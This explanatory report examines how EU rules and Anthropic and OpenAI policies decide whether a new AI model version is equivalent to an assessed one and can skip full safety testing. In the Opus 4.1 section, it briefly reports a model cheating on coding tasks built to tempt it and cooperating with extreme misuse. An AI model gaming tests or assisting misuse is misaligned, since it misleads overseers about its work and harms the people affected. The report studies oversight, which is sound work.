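Such proofs suit lower-precision copies best, because those should match the original on every input. A fine-tuned version should behave differently on some prompts, so the company would first have to define where the two must agree. That is easy for a network that reads five sensors, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "requests unrelated to medicine". The proof would also not cover how the two models behave after fine-tuning, which is when the bilingual model and its English-only counterpart differed.

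## What do current rules and company policies accept as equivalence?

Companies have to decide whether a new version of a model differs enough from an assessed one to need its own full assessment. No regulator asks them to prove that the two models agree on every input. Companies rely on benchmark scores, what they know about how they made the model, and their own judgment, and the rules vary in how much weight they give to each.

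### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly meaning large-scale harms from those models' abilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can do this and lists four risks that every such developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and people losing control of a model.

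The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the EU accepts it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and adds that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it, according to their statement in the *AI Act Documents*. The Commission's AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

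Under the code, a company can claim that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". It makes the claim for one risk at a time, and nothing in the text stops it from choosing a different reference model for each risk. A reference model has to meet three requirements:

1. It was on the market before the code came out on July 10, 2025, or its developer put it through the full assessment, judged the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
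2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models. To use another developer's model, the company needs everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the weights.
3. There is no other good reason to think the risk unacceptable.

The date is a generous concession, since a model from June 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody ever assessed it to the code's standard. This matters less each year, though, because a new model that clearly beats a 2025 model on benchmarks can't qualify as similarly safe.

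### Three conditions for "similarly safe"

The company must look for ways the new model could cause serious harm and foresee none that differs materially from those of the reference model. For example, if the reference model could help a criminal group break into a hospital's network, a new model that could run the whole attack by itself would create a different scenario. This condition compares lists of possible harms rather than what the models do, so it supports none of the five claims of equivalence. Like a coverage argument, it fails if there is a harm nobody has thought of.

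The company must also compare the two models' scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks". On each one, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", though the company may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. This supports only the weakest claim, equal average scores, and only in one direction, since the new model may score lower. The two models could still get different questions right, and nobody has to compare their whole replies.

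Taken literally, "all" is very strict. If a company runs two identical models on ten benchmarks, and luck gives the new one an even chance of scoring higher on each, the chance that it never scores higher is 1 in 1,024. The result therefore depends heavily on the margin of error, and the code doesn't give a number for it.

Companies must also allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which makes it harder for a new model to qualify. As the earlier calculation showed, a tie on 500 questions is consistent with a true difference of about 5 points. The new model would therefore have to score about 5 points lower before a company could rule out any improvement. Few new models would qualify if a company applied the safety margin strictly, but many would if it interpreted "negligible" loosely.

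Finally, there must be no known differences between the two models that the company could reasonably foresee causing a material increase in risk. Training records count here, so a company that had added virology papers to the training data would know of a difference even if the scores matched. But a company that investigates less knows of fewer differences. What it can reasonably foresee also depends on what researchers have discovered so far. For example, few developers would have foreseen emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. This condition doesn't support any of the five claims either, unless the company has looked hard for differences.

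The list of differences that count rightly includes safeguards. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted customers can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. The two should therefore have equal capabilities, but Mythos would not be similarly safe if Anthropic opened it to everyone.

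### Do the elicitation rules apply to those benchmarks?

Scores depend on elicitation, so it matters how hard a company has to try on the light-weight benchmarks. The answer takes three steps through the text:

1. The appendix on similarly safe models (2.2) requires the company to run the benchmarks "pursuant to Measure 3.2".
2. Measure 3.2 lists benchmarks as one kind of model evaluation and refers companies to Appendix 3 for how to carry out evaluations.
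3. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation, for example with fine-tuning, scaffolds and more computing power during tests. The company must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and give it the kinds of tools that customers are likely to connect.

The most natural reading is that a company can't just run a multiple-choice test with a plain prompt, which makes the score condition much stronger. If both models are elicited more thoroughly than that and the new one scores no higher, the company can claim that the new model is no more capable on the tested tasks, for attackers up to the assumed level of skill. This is a limited, one-sided version of equal capability under any elicitation.

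The code's elicitation rules seem to apply to the "light-weight" tests in Appendix 2.2. That appendix refers to Measure 3.2, and the code's list of exemptions for similarly safe models does not include the elicitation rules. A company could argue for a weaker reading, because Appendix 3 describes the evaluations that belong to the full assessment, and another measure allows "lighter-touch model evaluations that need not adhere to Appendix 3" at chosen points in a model's life. "Light-weight" sounds similar to "lighter-touch", but Appendix 2.2 does not refer to that measure.

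The text is less clear about the reference model. If its scores come from before the code, its developer may have made little effort to elicit its best performance. A fair comparison would require rerunning the benchmarks on both models with current methods. Even then, the old model would have an advantage because users have had months to learn how to prompt it.

### What the status exempts a company from

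| What the company would otherwise do | When it is exempt |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | The model is similarly safe for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The model is similarly safe for that risk |
| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, if the model is among its most capable | The model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified |
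| Publish a summary of its report, where this helps to assess or reduce risks | The model is similarly safe |

The company still has to identify risks, monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and justify its claim to the AI Office. It may reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The exemptions mostly affect outsiders, who get neither the access nor the published summary. Outsiders are the most likely to find what the company's benchmarks missed, as users of GPT-3 and Claude did, so a company that wrongly claims the status is less likely to discover its mistake.

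If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped. During that time, the new model can stay on sale without an outside evaluation. Other parts of the code still require a company that finds a risk unacceptable to restrict or withdraw the model, or improve its safeguards.

The code contains another comparison with fewer conditions. A company doesn't have to follow the rules on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with published weights, presumably because a thief could download the better model instead. But a thief can modify stolen weights in any way, including by fine-tuning them for a narrow purpose. The company would therefore need to claim that its model is inferior under any elicitation, but the code doesn't require any particular benchmark,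 margin or elicitation effort.

### Updates to a model already on sale

Most new versions are fine-tuned copies of an existing model, and a company may not need "similarly safe" status for these. The Commission's separate guidelines treat a developer's work after a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and under the code one model can also have many versions.

A company that updates a model in this way has to revise its report if it has reasonable grounds to think the old safety justification no longer holds, for example because further training, access to more tools, or more computing power per answer has materially changed the model's capabilities. It must then finish a full assessment before it releases the change. If the company considers the change immaterial, it needs only the lighter-touch tests, which don't have to meet the elicitation rules. A company that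 fine-tunes an existing model can therefore face a vaguer standard than one that trains a new model from scratch and calls it similarly safe. The strength of the resulting claim of equivalence depends entirely on the evidence the company decides to collect.

### Anthropic's triggers

Company policies can influence the law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two things could trigger this:

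1. Automated tests in risky fields showed a gain worth at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic based the second trigger on elapsed time because it could not measure those improvements precisely. Below both limits, "no further testing is necessary", though the officer in charge of the policy could still order an assessment. The compute trigger supports a one-sided claim about average scores with a very wide margin, since a threefold gain would not set it off. The time limit is a crude but sensible allowance for latent capabilities, because people get better at eliciting them even when scores stay the same.

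Claude Opus 4.1 came out less than three months after Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic judged that it met neither trigger. The tests Anthropic ran voluntarily were all automated, with no human participants and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic also commissioned no new tests from its government partners before release, relying instead on outside assessments of Opus 4.

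Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, while Opus 4 solved 16. On 42 hard programming problems, Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 and Opus 4 solved 16.6. Opus 4.1 did worse on several AI research tasks. These mixed results fit Anthropic's description of the update as incremental, but 35 challenges are too few to show much. If we treat the two hacking results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from Opus 4.1 being 18 percentage points worse to 29 points better. Opus 4.1 would have failed the EU's score condition if "all" were taken literally, so Anthropic would have needed the allowances for error and minor gains.

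Neither trigger measured how the model behaved. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It was possibly worse on a set of coding tasks that tempt models to cheat, where it cheated on 12%, compared with 9% for Opus 4. A rule based only on capability does not account for either change.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The policy gives no number for "significantly", so Anthropic decides which models qualify. A model that doesn't qualify is still assessed in a later Risk Report,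 whereas under the 2025 rule a version below both limits could go without a new assessment. Anthropic may analyze similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. On automated tests in chemistry and biology, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this area because of other evidence. Anthropic is right to look beyond the scores, but a company could also use this approach to explain away a high score, so readers need to see the other evidence.

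Anthropic adds that it may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a task, for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its conclusions. That is reasonable if the cheaper tests are good at spotting such models, but if they aren't, the company skips the trials that could have shown its mistake. For cybersecurity, Anthropic ran five evaluations in addition to the comparison, and AISI tested Opus 5 separately. Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws.

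A model can also be riskier than the one it replaces without advancing its developer's capability frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model didn't advance the company's frontier and posed "very low" alignment risk, meaning risk from the model's own misbehavior, but that this risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

### How OpenAI carries results over

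OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers incremental updates that turn out to be unexpectedly more capable. It also covers changes in access that make an old assessment inapplicable, such as letting customers fine-tune a model. Otherwise, old results can generally carry over.

In December 2024, OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests for o1, its first full reasoning model, on a near-final version. Further training made later versions better at following instructions and producing the requested format. OpenAI decided the earlier results still applied because these were small changes to the same base model. This argument relies on the training record, which makes it unlikely that o1 had learned a new subject. But better instruction following can bring out abilities the model already had, which is why METR's guidelines put this kind of fine-tuning first.

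GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a pro setting that runs the same model with more computing power, working on a problem in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for this setting and treated the ordinary results as strong proxies. Because the weights are the same, the model has the same capability under any given elicitation. But the tests measured what the model did at one level of effort, and the pro setting gives every user more. Extra attempts can raise the success rate a great deal, as the Access@k figures showed. The ordinary results are therefore a good proxy only if the original tests allowed as much effort as the pro setting does. Under the EU code, extra computing power per answer is one of the changes that can require a new assessment.

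OpenAI's evidence for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 was weakest on AI self-improvement, where it relied on similar scores in tests of general intelligence. Those scores can show only that averages on those tests were equal. OpenAI also had to assume that any new skill at AI research would show up as higher general intelligence, which is plausible for a large gain but much less so for a narrow one.

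### Medical devices and the problem of drift

US law has a much older rule of this kind for medical devices. Under section 510(k), a manufacturer can sell many moderate-risk devices without the full approval process if it shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. For example, a drug pump with a new screen could easily qualify, but a pump that chooses the dose itself probably could not.

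A device cleared in this way can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up over many steps. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced a metal-on-metal hip implant that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010 back through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. A chain can also begin with a device that was on sale before the law changed in 1976 and never had a modern safety review, much as the EU code accepts models from before July 2025.

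Whether AI models can drift in the same way depends on what the company has to compare them with.

| Rule | What the new product is compared with | Can small gains add up? |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Any legally sold device, including one cleared the same way | Yes |
| EU code | A fully assessed model, or one from before July 2025 | Unclear |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The last model to have a comprehensive assessment | Only up to a fourfold gain or six months |
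| Anthropic, 2026 | All models with a published risk analysis | Yes, until the next Risk Report |

Suppose Anthropic releases three updates in a row, each with three times the effective compute of the one before, for a total gain of 27-fold. Under its 2025 rule, the second update would have triggered a comprehensive assessment, because it had nine times the effective compute of the last model assessed that way. Under the 2026 rule, a system card can count as a published risk analysis. If Anthropic considered each threefold gain insignificant and published an analysis in each system card, none of the three updates would trigger a separate analysis. A good system card would reduce the danger that the combined gain goes unexamined, and the next Risk Report would cover all three models.

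It is unclear whether the EU's code lets a similarly safe model become a reference model for another. A reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment", and Appendix 2.2 describes the steps as part of that process, including those a similarly safe model skips. On this reading, such a model hasn't completed the process and can't become a reference model, so no chain of equivalence claims can form. But a company could reply that the process itself allows the exemptions, so a model that used them has completed it. The AI Office could settle the question in the taskforce of signatories it chairs, which is meant to make companies apply the code consistently.

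If a company reviews every model that exceeds a fixed reference model, a series of small updates can't avoid scrutiny by each staying close to the one before. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that ruling out a dangerous level of AI research ability was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it wanted.

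### The case for shortcuts

For full assessments, the code suggests at least 20 business days, about four weeks, for most kinds of evaluation. OpenAI released versions of GPT-5.6 in July and August 2026, so testing each one fully could have taken about as long as the gap between them. Waiting for full tests can also delay safety improvements. If Anthropic had waited for a full round of tests on Opus 4.1, customers would have spent longer using Opus 4, which cooperated with extreme misuse more often.

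Frequent testing can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for an assessment every three months. The company later found that this pushed its teams to prioritize frequency over thorough testing and better methods. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic said the extra time improved elicitation. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic therefore extended the interval to six months. This is the best evidence for shortcuts in any of these policies, because it concerns the quality of the tests and not only the resources they take. Samwald and colleagues similarly say that companies need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

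Few people can run a good biology trial or a realistic cyberattack exercise. If they spend their time repeating old tests on a model that has learned a new output format, they have less time for a model that can do something new. But companies often use easier tests to decide which models are new in kind, so an update that had learned a skill those tests don't cover would look routine and get the least attention.

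These arguments justify skipping some of the slow, expensive work on routine updates, such as repeated trials with human volunteers. They are weaker reasons to skip elicitation on the new version, since fine-tuning it on a few examples for each dangerous skill takes few resources. They are hardly a reason to deny outside researchers access after release, since that access doesn't delay a launch.
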